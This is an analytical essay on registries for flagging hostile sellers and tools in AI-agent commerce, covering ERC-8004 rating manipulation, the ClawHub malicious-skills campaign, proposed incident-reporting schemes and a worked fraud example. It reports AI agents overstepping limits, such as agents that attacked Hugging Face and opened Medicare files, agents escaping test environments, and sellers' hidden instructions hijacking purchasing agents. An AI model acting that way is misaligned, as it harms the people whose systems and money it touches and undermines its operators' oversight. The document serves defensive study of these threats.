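The feedback is even less reliable. On each chain, at least 98.7% of it came with no evidence that the reviewer had paid the agent or given it a task. ERC-8004 doesn't set a scale, so reviewers have used the same field for ratings out of 5, ratings out of 100 and revenue in dollars. A plain average of such numbers means little and is easy to manipulate. One agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would reduce it to zero. The median would prevent this, but someone with enough accounts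 could still outvote the honest reviewers.

Many reviewers probably control several accounts. The researchers traced where each reviewer's account got its first coins and flagged those that shared a source. They flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base. These figures may be too high, because strangers who bought their first coins from the same exchange could look like one person. Without the flagged reviewers, 86.8% of rated agents on Base would have no feedback, compared with 15.8% on Ethereum.

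There was little money to steal in this period, as the median agent on Base had received only $0.70 in payments that the researchers could attribute to it. But a fake rating there cost about a quarter of a cent, so manipulation could still be profitable, and the incentive would grow if agents handled larger sums.

The owner of an ERC-8004 identity can sell it. Feedback is attached to the identity, so it presumably goes to the buyer. This would let a cheat buy a good record, and an honest company might not notice that the identity it bought had a bad one. Since the blockchain shows every transfer, a registry could start a new record whenever the owner changes. But a cheat could then clear its own record by transferring the identity to another of its accounts, so the registry would have to treat every new record as untrusted at first.

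### When a new name is free

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) studied what happens when people can freely change their names. In their model, strangers meet in pairs, and each can cooperate or cheat. Everyone can see what has been done under each name, but anyone can come back under a new one. If people treat newcomers as well as established members, a cheater loses nothing by returning under a new name.

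Cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues" by behaving well for a while even though established members treat them badly. A cheat who takes a new name has to go through this period again. Friedman and Resnick prove that, in a large group whose members sometimes make mistakes, no other convention can sustain much more cooperation. Honest newcomers are treated badly because some new names belong to old cheats.

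Suppose a seller makes $10 on an honest sale and $60 by taking the money and sending nothing. Buyers' agents pay established sellers immediately but withhold payment for a new seller's first ten sales until the goods arrive. The new seller can't cheat during those sales, and the delays cost it $6 each, or $60 in total. Cheating one customer later would earn it $50 more than an honest sale, but this would not be worthwhile if the registry listed the seller immediately, because it would lose a name that had cost $60 to establish.

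But if the seller can cheat 20 customers before the registry lists it, the extra profit is $1,000, and buyers would have to hold back payment for about 167 sales to make cheating unprofitable. A slow registry therefore hurts honest newcomers as well as victims. Even ten delayed sales would cost someone who sells ten things a year $60 of a $100 profit, while a company with 1,000 sales a year would hardly notice the loss.

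AI agents make the problem worse because software can create thousands of names in minutes. It can also fake the record a newcomer is required to build. If a new seller needs ten completed sales, its operator can create ten buyers and trade with them. Only sales to independent buyers should count, so the registry needs a way to tell whether buyers are independent.

### Deposits, verified operators and allowlists

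A deposit lets buyers trust a new seller immediately, because the seller loses the deposit if it cheats. In the example with 20 victims, the deposit would need to be just over $1,000. An honest seller that borrowed this at 10% interest would pay $100 a year. That is 1% of the profit of the company with 1,000 sales, but the entire profit of the person with ten. If the registry listed a cheat after two frauds instead of 20, a deposit of just over $100 would be enough, and borrowing it would cost $10 a year.

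Friedman and Resnick considered entry fees, which also allow people to trust newcomers but exclude those who expect to earn little. Honest sellers would get a refundable deposit back, but someone has to decide who loses it. At the 38% precision in the earlier example, a rule that took the deposit of every listed party would mostly punish innocent ones. It would also let extortionists demand $500 from a seller by threatening a false report that would cost the seller $1,000.

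Reviewers could pay deposits too. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* suggests that a reviewer might lose the deposit after a successful dispute, or that a review might count for more if the reviewer had paid the agent more. Weighting reviews by payment is weak on its own, because an operator can pay its own agent from another account and lose only the transaction fees.

A registry could also verify the operator. The OpenID Foundation recommends giving each agent its own credentials, linked to both its software and the person or organization it acts for. Many people now share their passwords with agents, so logs don't show whether the person or the agent acted. With linked credentials, a registry could list a single agent if it was hijacked, or all of an operator's agents if the operator committed fraud.

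One person can get around verification by setting up several companies or using stolen documents. Verification also takes honest newcomers time and money, and it may exclude people who lack the right papers. But it makes it much harder for a listed seller to return than if the seller only had to create a new key. A registry could require verification only of sellers that want immediate payment for expensive goods.

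An allowlist is the harshest policy for newcomers. If buyers' agents deal only with 500 approved sellers, they shut out honest newcomers along with swindlers using new names. The OpenID Foundation also says that manual allowlists don't scale when agents from many organizations deal with one another. It is more reasonable to use an allowlist to speed up payment. An agent could pay approved sellers immediately and everyone else once the goods arrive, so newcomers could still sell.

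*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) recommends limited experiments with identifiers for AI systems, mainly where the systems could have a large effect, such as when they make payments. A payment service could limit how many requests it accepts from an AI system without an ID, but should still let it use the service. This would slow down a scammer running thousands of agents without IDs, without shutting out an honest person who has one.

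### Privacy and anonymity

An identifier that lets a registry recognize a cheat also lets companies track honest people. If someone's agent used the same key at a pharmacy and on a job site, the two businesses could combine their records. Meunier and Major therefore advise against tying a key to a particular person, and against long-lived, globally unique identifiers unless they are strictly necessary. But a registry needs lasting identifiers, at least for the parties it lists.

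*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) leaves open when an agent's ID should lead to information about its user and how to prevent attackers from using IDs to target particular agents and their users. For example, a scammer who learned that an agent had fallen for a fake payment instruction could look for the same ID elsewhere and try again.

A registry of hostile sellers can avoid part of this problem because it mainly needs to identify sellers. A buyer's agent could use a different key with every seller and give a lasting identity only to the registry, and only when it reports a fraud. This protects buyers, but not private individuals who sell a phone or a bicycle and would rather not publish their names.

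Friedman and Resnick describe a system that prevents people from replacing their names but keeps their identities hidden. A trusted organization checks each person's identity once and certifies only one name for them in a particular market. It uses a blind signature, which lets it certify the name without seeing it, so nobody can connect the name to the person.

For AI agents, the name would have to belong to the operator, since one person can run thousands of agents. Operators could still lend or sell their names, and someone would have to pay for the identity checks. Mistakes would also become more serious, because a wrongly listed seller who couldn't start again under a new name would be shut out of the market until the registry corrected its entry.

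## How warnings about hostile agents and tools are shared today

In one well-documented case, people had to quickly find, report and remove a large number of hostile add-ons from ClawHub, the store for an open-source AI agent called OpenClaw. The store's add-ons, called skills, are packages of instructions, sometimes with code, that teach the agent a task such as summarizing videos. A skill can use any files, passwords and accounts that the agent can. In early 2026, anyone with a week-old account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, could publish one.

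### Why the counts of malicious skills differ

The security company Koi (2026) checked all 2,857 skills then in ClawHub and judged 341 of them malicious. It attributed 335 of these to one campaign. Those skills had professional-looking documentation that told users to install a supposedly necessary program that stole passwords and cryptocurrency.

*ClawHavoc*, a report by the Chinese antivirus company Antiy, dates that disclosure to 1 February 2026 and gives a much higher total four days later. The software security company Snyk (2026) published a much lower total on the same day as Antiy.

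| Source | Date | Skills examined | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | 1 February | All 2,857 in ClawHub | 341 |
| Antiy | 5 February | ClawHub's whole history, including removed skills | At least 1,184 |
| Snyk | 5 February | 3,984 from ClawHub and another collection, skills.sh | 76 confirmed |
| Koi | 16 February | More than 10,700 in ClawHub | 824 |

Antiy's total is the highest largely because it includes skills that ClawHub had already removed. Snyk's count of 76 malicious skills is a minimum, because it includes only skills that a person confirmed as malicious, and people reviewed hundreds of the 3,984 skills rather than all of them. Snyk's article also reports 1,467 skills with at least one security flaw, including passwords that honest developers had stored carelessly, but its headline calls these malicious payloads. If a registry listed all 1,467 as hostile, only about 5% of its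 entries would be confirmed malicious skills.

Even the highest count seems to be incomplete. Antiy traced the 1,184 skills it counted to 12 accounts, but two of the malicious skills that Snyk found came from an account not among them. Antiy attributed 19 skills to the account zaycv, while Snyk attributed more than 40. Threat-intelligence feeds disagree in much the same way, but these two companies were searching the same store.

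Estimates of the malicious share vary too. Koi's first count works out at 12%. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, cites Bitdefender's figure of about 17% for skills analyzed in the first few weeks. The share was apparently far lower by 31 May. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports that ClawHub's automated review classified 206 of 67,453 skills, or 0.3%, as malicious. These figures don't measure a trend because their definitions differ, but the store had also grown enormously and removed many bad skills. If 0.3% of skills are malicious, a scanner that caught all of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the others would raise more than three false alarms for each malicious skill it caught.

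### From a report to a removal

Koi gave ClawHub its full list of malicious skills. By 3 February, according to Antiy, an advisory on GitHub announced that people had removed them by hand. On 5 February, Snyk found that eight of the 76 skills it had confirmed as malicious were still available, and four of the eight had names on Koi's list. Antiy dates two of those four, base-agent and bybit-agent, to 28 and 29 January, so they had apparently been in the store for at least a week. Antiy also found 60 malicious skills from one account still online. They had been downloaded 14,285 times in total, though a download doesn't prove that anyone ran the malware.

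Meanwhile, the attackers kept publishing malicious skills. According to Antiy's timeline, seven accounts released 386 of them on 31 January, and only a handful appeared before that. If the timeline is complete, about two thirds of the 1,184 appeared on or after 1 February, the day Koi made the campaign public.

Removing skills by name was unlikely to keep up with new uploads. Many names on Koi's list differ only in a random ending, such as auto-updater-161ks and auto-updater-2yq87, so the attackers could create replacements automatically. Blocking accounts would have been more efficient, since two accounts published 90% of the skills that Antiy counted. But a new account qualified to publish after only a week, and an attacker could prepare several in advance.

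ClawHub then let users report skills. Each logged-in user can have up to 20 active reports, and the store automatically hides a skill once three users have reported it. This is fast because nobody has to wait for staff, but one person with three accounts could hide a competitor's skill. Antiy considered the feature necessary but far from sufficient, and recommended adding automated scanning and a dedicated response team.

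OpenClaw also arranged for VirusTotal to check every skill. ClawHub looks up the skill's hash, a digital fingerprint, in VirusTotal's database. If VirusTotal has no analysis of that package, ClawHub uploads it, and a language model describes what the instructions and code would do. ClawHub automatically approves skills that the model classifies as benign, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It repeats the scans daily in case a harmless skill becomes malicious.

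OpenClaw acknowledges that a clean scan doesn't prove a skill is safe, because harmful instructions in ordinary English may not match any known virus. It also expects some false positives, which publishers can contest by email. Its announcement sets no deadline for responding to them, whereas Lewis and Sergeant's rules for email blocklists require a reply within seven days.

### When three scanners disagree

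By May, ClawHub was combining VirusTotal with two other scanners. One looked for dangerous patterns in code and text. The other, NVIDIA's SkillSpector, looked for risky instructions and permissions a skill didn't need. A language model, nearly always GPT-5.5, produced the final verdict from the scanners' findings.

The scanners' results rarely agreed. Koc and colleagues found only 468 skills, 0.69% of the total, that all three scanners flagged. Of the skills that any scanner flagged, 82% were flagged by only one, partly because the scanners look for different things. VirusTotal flagged 73% of the 206 malicious skills, mostly for malware in their files, while SkillSpector flagged only 14 of the 206. However, SkillSpector flagged 75% of the 25,504 skills with a final verdict of suspicious.

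These results are a reason not to require every source to agree before listing anything. If ClawHub had blocked only the skills that all three scanners flagged, it would have blocked at most 14 of the 206. A similar rule excluded most of the submissions from the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition's volunteers.

The study can't establish which scanner was right. Its authors work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, and they compared the scanners with verdicts from a model that had already seen the scanners' results. They plan to add human judgments in a later version.

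Koi offers its own list to agents through a skill called Clawdex. An OpenClaw agent can look up a skill in Koi's database before installing it from ClawHub, and can also check the skills it already has. This is close to how a mail server uses a blocklist, but Clawdex covers only add-ons, so it can't warn an agent about a dishonest seller. Koi also sells security software, and its announcement gives no error rate for Clawdex.

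### Ratings of products and reports of conduct

A rating estimates how risky a product is to use, while a report of hostile conduct records what a particular party did. Most "suspicious" verdicts in ClawHub are probably closer to ratings. According to Koc and colleagues, an alert from SkillSpector often means that a skill could do a lot of damage, not that anyone has abused it. A legitimate skill for managing a bank account could easily warrant such an alert.

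SecureAuth (2026), which sells identity-security software, opened its Agent Trust Registry to the public in April. The registry covers AI agents widely used in business, and for each one it lists a trust score, an assessment of how well the agent's identity is verified, governance information, and advice on safe use. SecureAuth calls the registry vendor-neutral and the industry's first open registry of its kind, but it makes these claims in a press release that also promotes its product for controlling agents.

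The release doesn't mention any way to report an agent that has cheated someone. A good score would also offer little protection against many frauds. If a seller uses a well-secured, highly rated agent to sell a phone that doesn't exist, the buyer loses the money even if the agent's rating is accurate.

VirusTotal's verdicts are closer to accusations, but they are about files. In June 2026, VirusTotal (2026) described a new source of verdicts, the security company Knostic, which assesses add-ons for code editors. Each add-on gets a verdict of benign, suspicious or malicious, and a risk level. Having both is useful because an honest developer's mistake can be as dangerous as a deliberate backdoor, but only the backdoor is a reason to distrust the developer's other work. A seller who never publishes software would not appear in such a database.

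Another shared system, the Gold Eagle clearinghouse, collects reports of software flaws. Companies can use these reports to decide what to repair, but the reports don't identify parties to avoid.

No working registry of hostile counterparties for AI agents appears to exist. The nearest candidates either list dangerous add-ons or rate products. Most feedback on ERC-8004 identities includes no evidence that the reviewer ever dealt with the agent.

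### The planned AI-ISAC

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC). It would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than an industry, according to Cybersecurity Dive. AI companies would probably use it to exchange warnings and brief the government, which could then alert other businesses.

On 3 February 2026, Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, said that a draft memo on the AI information-sharing center was still going through the government and that he knew of no launch date. He wanted to avoid duplicating private groups, and he hoped to design the center well enough that the industry wouldn't later feel it needed a parallel group, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*.

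IT-ISAC, the center for the information technology industry, thinks the AI-ISAC would duplicate existing centers. Its *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues that AI is one of many tools attackers use, and that nobody has set up separate ISACs for phishing or malware. Existing centers already discuss AI threats, exchange warnings with each other and have trusted channels to the government. They also know how an attack is likely to affect their own industries. IT-ISAC says that if officials have intelligence about AI threats, nothing prevents them from sharing it now.

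IT-ISAC has an interest in the outcome because a new center could compete with it for members and attention. Its argument is still convincing for attacks that use AI against ordinary targets. A hospital that receives a phishing email needs much the same warning whether a person or a language model wrote it.

The argument is weaker when AI agents are the targets. A seller's hidden instructions could hijack purchasing agents at a hospital, a bank and a furniture company the same afternoon, and each organization might report the attack to a different center or to none. The developer of the model behind all three agents might be best placed to fix the weakness. Existing centers could handle this if they quickly passed such reports to each other and to AI developers, which would probably be cheaper than creating a new organization.

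### The proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange

Six months after Andersen spoke, the industry proposed something very like a parallel group. On 4 August, the Open Secure AI Alliance, launched by NVIDIA, Microsoft and other companies on 27 July, published a draft plan for the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes a confidential system for reporting AI security incidents and near misses, and cites NASA's aviation safety reporting system as a model.

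Members would report incidents in which an AI system enters or exploits someone else's system without permission, exposes confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects the activity is unauthorized. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), the draft states that "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable." A company would therefore have to report an agent that attacked a real system it mistook for a simulation. Members would also preserve evidence, including prompts, records of the agent's actions and the credentials it used.

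The proposed deadlines, as Axios and Cybersecurity Dive report them, are as follows.

| Deadline | What the member would do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notify affected organizations |
| 72 hours | Notify customers of a credible exposure of their data |
| Four business days | Send SAFE an initial confidential report |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary factual report, when appropriate |
| 90 days | Provide an update on repairs |

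SAFE would look for failures common to several members, then publish tests, detection rules and safer settings. For instance, if two companies' agents had escaped from a test environment in similar ways, other companies could use the resulting test to check their own.

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* that the usual system for disclosing software flaws doesn't suit agents. When an agent misuses access it should never have had, there may be no faulty program to patch. He expects reports of near misses to be the most valuable because near misses otherwise stay private.

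They are also the easiest reports to withhold, because a company whose agent probed a system and failed to get in may be the only one that knows. Confidentiality makes honest reporting less risky for the company, but SAFE would have the same free-riding problem as an ISAC. The Linux Foundation says that SAFE is about shared learning rather than blame or enforcement, so compliance with the deadlines may depend heavily on goodwill.

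No registry of hostile agents exists, and SAFE would not substitute for one. It asks organizations to report failures of AI systems, often their own, and a swindler has no reason to join. Taking a payment and never shipping the goods also doesn't fit any of SAFE's main types of reportable incident. But an honest operator could report that attackers had hijacked its agent, which would help a registry avoid treating the operator as a fraudster.

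On 2 September, the alliance moved to the Linux Foundation, which no single vendor controls. The next day, Campus Technology's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026) still described SAFE as a proposal.

### How long two disclosures took

Two incidents in 2026 involving agents run by OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, show how long it can take to learn what an agent has done and who runs it. Neither involved a seller cheating a buyer's agent, but they give an idea of the delays a reporting system would face.

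OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, according to the technical report it published in August. Other companies could therefore learn about the attack four days before OpenAI linked it to its agents.

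SAFE's four-day deadline would have made little difference to those nine days. If the deadline had run from when OpenAI identified its agents, the first confidential report would have been due on 24 July, eight days after the victim's own disclosure. Contributors from Hugging Face later helped write the SAFE proposal.

The second delay was much longer. An OpenAI agent opened files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, on 18 June, and the Australian government heard about it 84 days later, on 10 September. Under SAFE's proposed timetable, a member that recognized such an incident immediately would have notified the affected organization as soon as possible and, where appropriate, published a preliminary report by mid-July.

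A reporting deadline can't make an operator notice an incident sooner, so the operator's own monitoring matters as much as the rules. Victims can't always make up for poor monitoring. Hugging Face could warn others because it knew about the attack, but an organization can't report that an agent opened its files if it doesn't know this happened.

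## A worked example: listing a seller that exploits purchasing agents

Quillbury Software is an invented online shop that offers a $100 license for a photo editor, $5 less than other shops charge. It takes payment from purchasing agents and never sends the license key. All numbers about Quillbury, its customers and the registry that lists it are illustrative, while numbers attributed to a named source are real.

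AI tools already recommend some fake shops. According to CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store*, Podqi, which monitors intellectual property infringement, asked popular AI tools where to buy particular brands. More than 18% of the answers drew on a fake, infringing or invalid website. That category is broader than fraud, and Podqi has a commercial interest in the problem. But in one case Perplexity recommended a fake shop as the official website of the clothing brand Stussy.

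### From the first payment to a listing

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Monday, 09:00 | Quillbury opens and starts taking ten orders an hour |
| 09:05 | An agent pays and expects its key within an hour |
| 11:00 | The agent reports Quillbury to the registry |
| 12:00 | A second buyer reports Quillbury, and the registry asks the shop for proof of delivery |
| 15:00 | Quillbury has sent no proof, so the registry lists it |
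| 17:00 | Another company's agent looks up Quillbury before paying and finds the entry |
| Tuesday, 09:00 | Quillbury abandons its name, domain and payment account |

The agent that reports at 11:00 sends the registry Quillbury's offer, proof of payment, the promised delivery time and its messages with Quillbury. The marketplace may still have recorded the sale as completed, which would seem to contradict the complaint. In the simulated market that Wang and colleagues built, the platform recorded a sale as completed once both sides confirmed it, and some agents confirmed without the required evidence. The registry therefore shouldn't dismiss a complaint just because of the marketplace's record.

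It makes sense to ask the seller for proof, because an honest shop can usually show that it sent a key, while a buyer can hardly prove that nothing arrived. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) proposes a similar rule for insurance claims, under which a provider that submits no evidence within three days loses the claim. Quillbury disappears after one day, so a three-day deadline would be too long to stop it. An automated shop can respond within three hours, but an honest person running a shop by hand may be asleep. The registry could therefore list a seller that has sent no proof after three hours, mark the entry as provisional and keep accepting evidence for three days.

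An AI agent could review the evidence, but it might judge it poorly. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes a simulated dispute in which an agent ran an escrow service, which holds a buyer's money until the goods arrive. The agent noticed that the buyer's and seller's tracking numbers didn't match and blocked the payment to the seller. But it believed the seller's unsupported claim about the delivery address, so it froze the money instead of refunding the buyer.

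This timetable is possible only because the key was due within an hour. If Quillbury had sold phones with five-day delivery, nobody would have had grounds to complain until Saturday, four days after the shop vanished.

The closest existing lists of dishonest sellers are probably those kept by card networks, such as Mastercard's MATCH. According to Stripe's *Terminated merchant files*, when a bank that handles a shop's card payments closes the shop's account, it must add the shop to MATCH within one business day if the shop qualifies. A shop qualifies, for example, if its disputed payments in a single month exceed 1% of its Mastercard transactions and total at least $5,000. Quillbury took $6,000 in its first six hours, so it would qualify if every customer disputed the payment. But the shop might already have closed by the time the bank listed it.

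A MATCH entry also contains the owner's name, address and tax number, so the owner will have trouble opening another shop after the first one has gone.

### How many attacks the listing prevents

A simple formula estimates the share of attacks that a registry prevents:

share prevented = coverage × share of agents that query × (1 − delay / lifetime).

Delay is the time between a seller's first fraud and when the registry lists the seller. Lifetime is how long the seller uses the same identity. If the delay is longer than the lifetime, the registry lists an identity the seller has already abandoned, so the listing prevents none of that seller's fraud.

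Quillbury would receive 240 orders in 24 hours. The first 60 arrive before the listing, so the registry can prevent the other 180, or 75%. If the registry covers 60% of such attacks and every agent queries it, it prevents 60% × 75% = 45% of orders to such sellers. If each seller disappeared after eight hours, only 20 of its 80 orders would come after the listing, and the registry would prevent 15%. If only half of all agents queried the registry, both the 45% and the 15% would halve.

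| Lifetime of the identity | Prevented with a six-hour delay | Prevented with a one-hour delay |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 0% | 45% |
| 8 hours | 15% | 52.5% |
| 24 hours | 45% | 57.5% |
| 7 days | 58% | 60% |

Faster listing helps a lot against short-lived sellers but hardly at all against sellers that stay active for a week. Real lifetimes vary too much to say which kind is typical. *An Overview of 7726 User Reports* (2025) found a median lifetime of 118 days for web domains used in text-message scams, but cites an earlier study with a median of about half an hour.

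Coverage and delay can also get worse together. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Phishing Websites Hosted on Free Web Hosting Domains* (2022) measured how well Google Safe Browsing, a list of dangerous websites, detected fake login pages. Safe Browsing listed 74.2% of the pages that attackers hosted themselves, with a median delay of 51 minutes, but only 18.4% of those on free hosting services, with a median delay of six hours. If every page had stayed online for 24 hours and every browser had used the list, the formula would give roughly 72% prevention for self-hosted pages and 14% for pages on free hosting.

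The formula assumes that attacks come at a steady rate, which is probably too optimistic. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) found signs in 43.4% of its simulated-market tests that sellers' agents intended to exploit the opening period, before buyers' feedback arrived. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) cites research in which 75% of visitors to phishing pages arrived before anyone had detected the pages. If half of Quillbury's orders came in its first six hours, the registry would prevent 30% of attacks instead of 45%.

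The formula also assumes that agents always refuse listed sellers. For some purchases, they would do better to go ahead.

### When to refuse a listed seller

Suppose an honest deal would gain the buyer V, a hostile one would lose it L, and the probability that the seller is hostile is *p*. If the agent pays, its expected gain is (1 − *p*)V − *p*L. If it refuses, it gains nothing. Refusing is therefore better when *p*L is greater than (1 − *p*)V, which is the same as

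*p* > V / (V + L).

For the photo editor, V is $5, because the buyer could get the same license elsewhere for $5 more, and L is the $100 payment. The threshold is 5/105, or about 5%. In the opening example, 38% of the registry's entries were actually hostile. If 38% is the agent's best estimate of the chance that Quillbury is hostile, the agent should refuse, even though the seller is more likely to be honest. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) similarly argues that a bank can be right to decline a large credit card payment that is probably legitimate.

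Suppose a different listed shop sells a $5 font that nobody else has and that is worth $25 to the buyer. V is $20, L is $5 and the threshold is 80%. Since 38% is below the threshold, the agent should buy the font.

The payment method can also change the answer. If the buyer's card company would refund $95 of the $100 license, L would fall to $5 and the threshold would rise to 50%, so paying Quillbury would become a reasonable risk. ConsumerAffairs' *Two banks warn AI shopping bots can be used by scammers* reports that banks worry about agents steering shoppers toward payment methods with weaker protection. An agent that steered shoppers this way would need to be stricter about which sellers it paid.

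The threshold counts only the buyer's gains and losses, not the sales that wrongly listed sellers lose. Responses other than refusal can reduce that harm.

### When escrow or a check is better

Suppose escrow costs the buyer $1 per purchase and always returns the money if the seller delivers nothing. The table shows the buyer's expected gain when there is a 38% chance that the seller is hostile.

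| Purchase | Pay directly | Refuse | Use escrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 license (V = $5, L = $100) | −$34.90 | $0 | $2.10 |
| $5 font (V = $20, L = $5) | $10.50 | $0 | $11.40 |

Escrow is best in both cases. For the license, it beats direct payment when the risk is above 1% and beats refusal when the risk is below 80%. For the font, it is best when the risk is between 20% and 95%. Escrow would waste money with most of the unlisted sellers in the opening example, because only 0.04% of them are hostile.

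If escrow failed to return the buyer's money in more than about 5.5% of frauds, refusing would be better for the license. Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad (2026), in *Agentic Settlement Protocol*, explain how this could happen. In their design, a blockchain contract holds the buyer's money. The service's operator pays the seller once it has evidence of delivery, and the buyer can reclaim the money if the hold expires first. But the design assumes the seller's own order system reports deliveries honestly, which Quillbury's would not. The buyer would then depend on a refund or a successful challenge. All three authors work for XDC AI, which would operate the service, and they have not yet measured how well it works.

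An agent could instead check the seller, for example by verifying its company registration. Suppose a free check catches 90% of hostile sellers and wrongly fails 5% of honest ones. de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, set out formulas that doctors can use to decide when a test is worth doing. With refusal in place of treatment, the check is worthwhile when *p* is between

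0.05V / (0.05V + 0.9L) and 0.95V / (0.95V + 0.1L).

For the license, checking the seller is worthwhile only if the chance that it is a cheat is between 0.3% and 32%. At 38%, the agent should refuse without checking, because one cheat in ten passes the check and the loss from buying from one would be too large. For the font, the range is 18% to 97%, so the agent should check the seller and buy if it passes. If the check cost money, both ranges would be narrower.

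Banks have a similar choice when they find a merchant in MATCH. They can, for example, investigate further, have the merchant add safeguards, or refuse it (Mastercard, 2026). But according to Stripe, most payment companies automatically reject listed businesses. Agents could easily do the same, since refusal is the simplest response to program.

### When the entry expires

Quillbury no longer needs its domain after Tuesday morning, so the domain's entry could expire after 30 days. An entry for a verified owner should last longer. *Uncovering Black-hat SEO based fake E-commerce scam groups* (2025) linked fake shops in Japanese data to the groups that seemed to run them. Of the 17 groups it examined closely, some were active from May 2022 to December 2024, while others soon disappeared.

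MATCH keeps entries for five years. A bank can remove an entry earlier only if the bank added it by mistake, or if the shop was listed for poor data security and has since fixed the problem. A shop that wins its payment disputes after being listed stays on the list, which is harsh on an honest business that had one bad month.

*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm et al., 2026) describes Cairn, a system at the other extreme that lets agents rate the tools, data sources and other agents they use. Cairn estimates how good these are, not whether they are fraudulent. Each rating loses half its weight every three days, so only about 0.1% of the weight remains after 30 days. This suits an unreliable service that may have been repaired, but it also means a fraudulent seller could wait a month for its bad ratings to fade.

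If purchasing agents refuse to deal with a listed seller, the registry will have little new evidence for deciding when the entry should expire. In a simulation of Cairn, the system identified persistent liars almost perfectly when agents chose partners at random, scoring 1.00 on a measure that combines precision and coverage. When agents dealt only with well-rated partners, the score fell to 0.07, because nobody used the liars and so nobody rated them. The lower score doesn't mean the liars did more harm, since the agents were also avoiding them. A registry of sellers could pay for a few test purchases through escrow before deciding whether to renew an entry.

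### A seller that only bargains hard

Suppose Quillbury delivers every license it sells, but talks one company's agent into paying $140 for one. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in commerce between agents, warns that sellers can write messages that exploit a language model's biases. One such bias is anchoring, in which a high opening price makes a lower one seem reasonable. The agent has overpaid by $35, but Quillbury didn't lie and the agent agreed to the price.

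Inconsistent preferences can cost an agent even more. An agent might prefer license A to B, B to C, and C to A, and be willing to pay $1 for any swap it prefers. If it starts with B, it will pay to swap B for A, then A for C, then C for B. It then has the license it started with and $3 less. A seller that repeated this 100 times would make $300 without making a false statement.

Consent is a fairly good test for spam, which recipients never agreed to receive, but a poor one for sales, since even fraud victims agreed to pay. If their consent doesn't count because the seller misled them, then the test is whether the seller deceived them, not whether they consented.

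Deception is easier to check. Wang and colleagues compared sellers' claims with records of what they owned, its condition and what they had already promised to others. This test would catch Quillbury's original fraud but not hard bargaining or the license swaps. However, a false claim doesn't prove bad intent. All five models in that study tried to promise one item to several buyers even under ordinary instructions. A registry could allow for mistakes by listing a seller only if it neither delivered the item nor refunded the buyer by a deadline.

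A definition based on deception also misses some attacks. A hidden instruction to pay twice, for example, may contain no false claim. Consent is useful here, because the operator never agreed to let sellers give the agent orders. A workable definition might therefore include both false claims that lead to a payment and attempts to take control of an agent.

The license swaps would still not count as hostile under this definition. I would be uneasy about that if the victim were a person who trusted an agent with their savings.

 

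A marketplace can settle such cases in advance. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that contracts or platform terms define acceptable conduct and give buyers time to cancel expensive deals. A marketplace could ban repeated swaps that return an agent to what it started with, and a seller that continued would be breaking a rule it had accepted.

People will still disagree about borderline cases. Chard and colleagues had two language models rate the same 3,306 comments by AI agents. The models agreed almost perfectly on very good and very bad comments, but differed by an average of 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the evidence was mixed. Complaints about sellers may well follow the same pattern.

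Such disagreement changes a registry's error rates even if the list stays the same. The opening example had 600 correct entries and 999 wrong ones. Suppose the market also has 5,000 hard bargainers, buyers report them too, and the registry adds 1,000 of them.

| | Only fraud is hostile | Hard bargaining is hostile too |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile sellers in the market | 1,000 | 6,000 |
| Correct entries | 600 | 1,600 |
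| Wrong entries | 1,999 | 999 |
| Precision | 23% | 62% |
| Coverage | 60% | 27% |

A buyer who cares only about fraud should therefore not rely on a precision of 62% calculated using a broader definition. Reason codes showing whether each complaint was about fraud or bargaining would solve much of this problem, because the buyer's agent could ignore the bargaining entries and get back to 38%. MATCH has such codes, which it needs because it lists bankrupt businesses alongside fraudulent ones.

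### Open queries or members-only access

If anyone can query the registry, Quillbury can look itself up, as botnet operators did with email blocklists. Suppose Quillbury checks every few minutes and switches to a new identity as soon as it finds an entry. Each identity then lasts about six hours, the same as the listing delay, so the registry prevents almost none of its attacks.

Members-only access makes this harder but protects fewer buyers. If members run 30% of all purchasing agents, the registry prevents 60% × 30% × 75% = 13.5% of attacks, compared with 45% if everyone can query it and no seller checks. Open access would still prevent more attacks as long as fewer than 70% came from sellers that checked and switched at once.

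Secrecy is also hard to maintain. If every agent used the registry, Quillbury's orders would suddenly stop when it was listed, and it would guess why. If only 30% did, its orders would fall from ten an hour to seven, which it might not notice. So the more buyers a secret listing protects, the sooner the seller is likely to discover it. The registry's request for proof of delivery at noon would also have warned Quillbury. The registry could skip that request, but honest sellers would lose their chance to answer a complaint before it harmed them.

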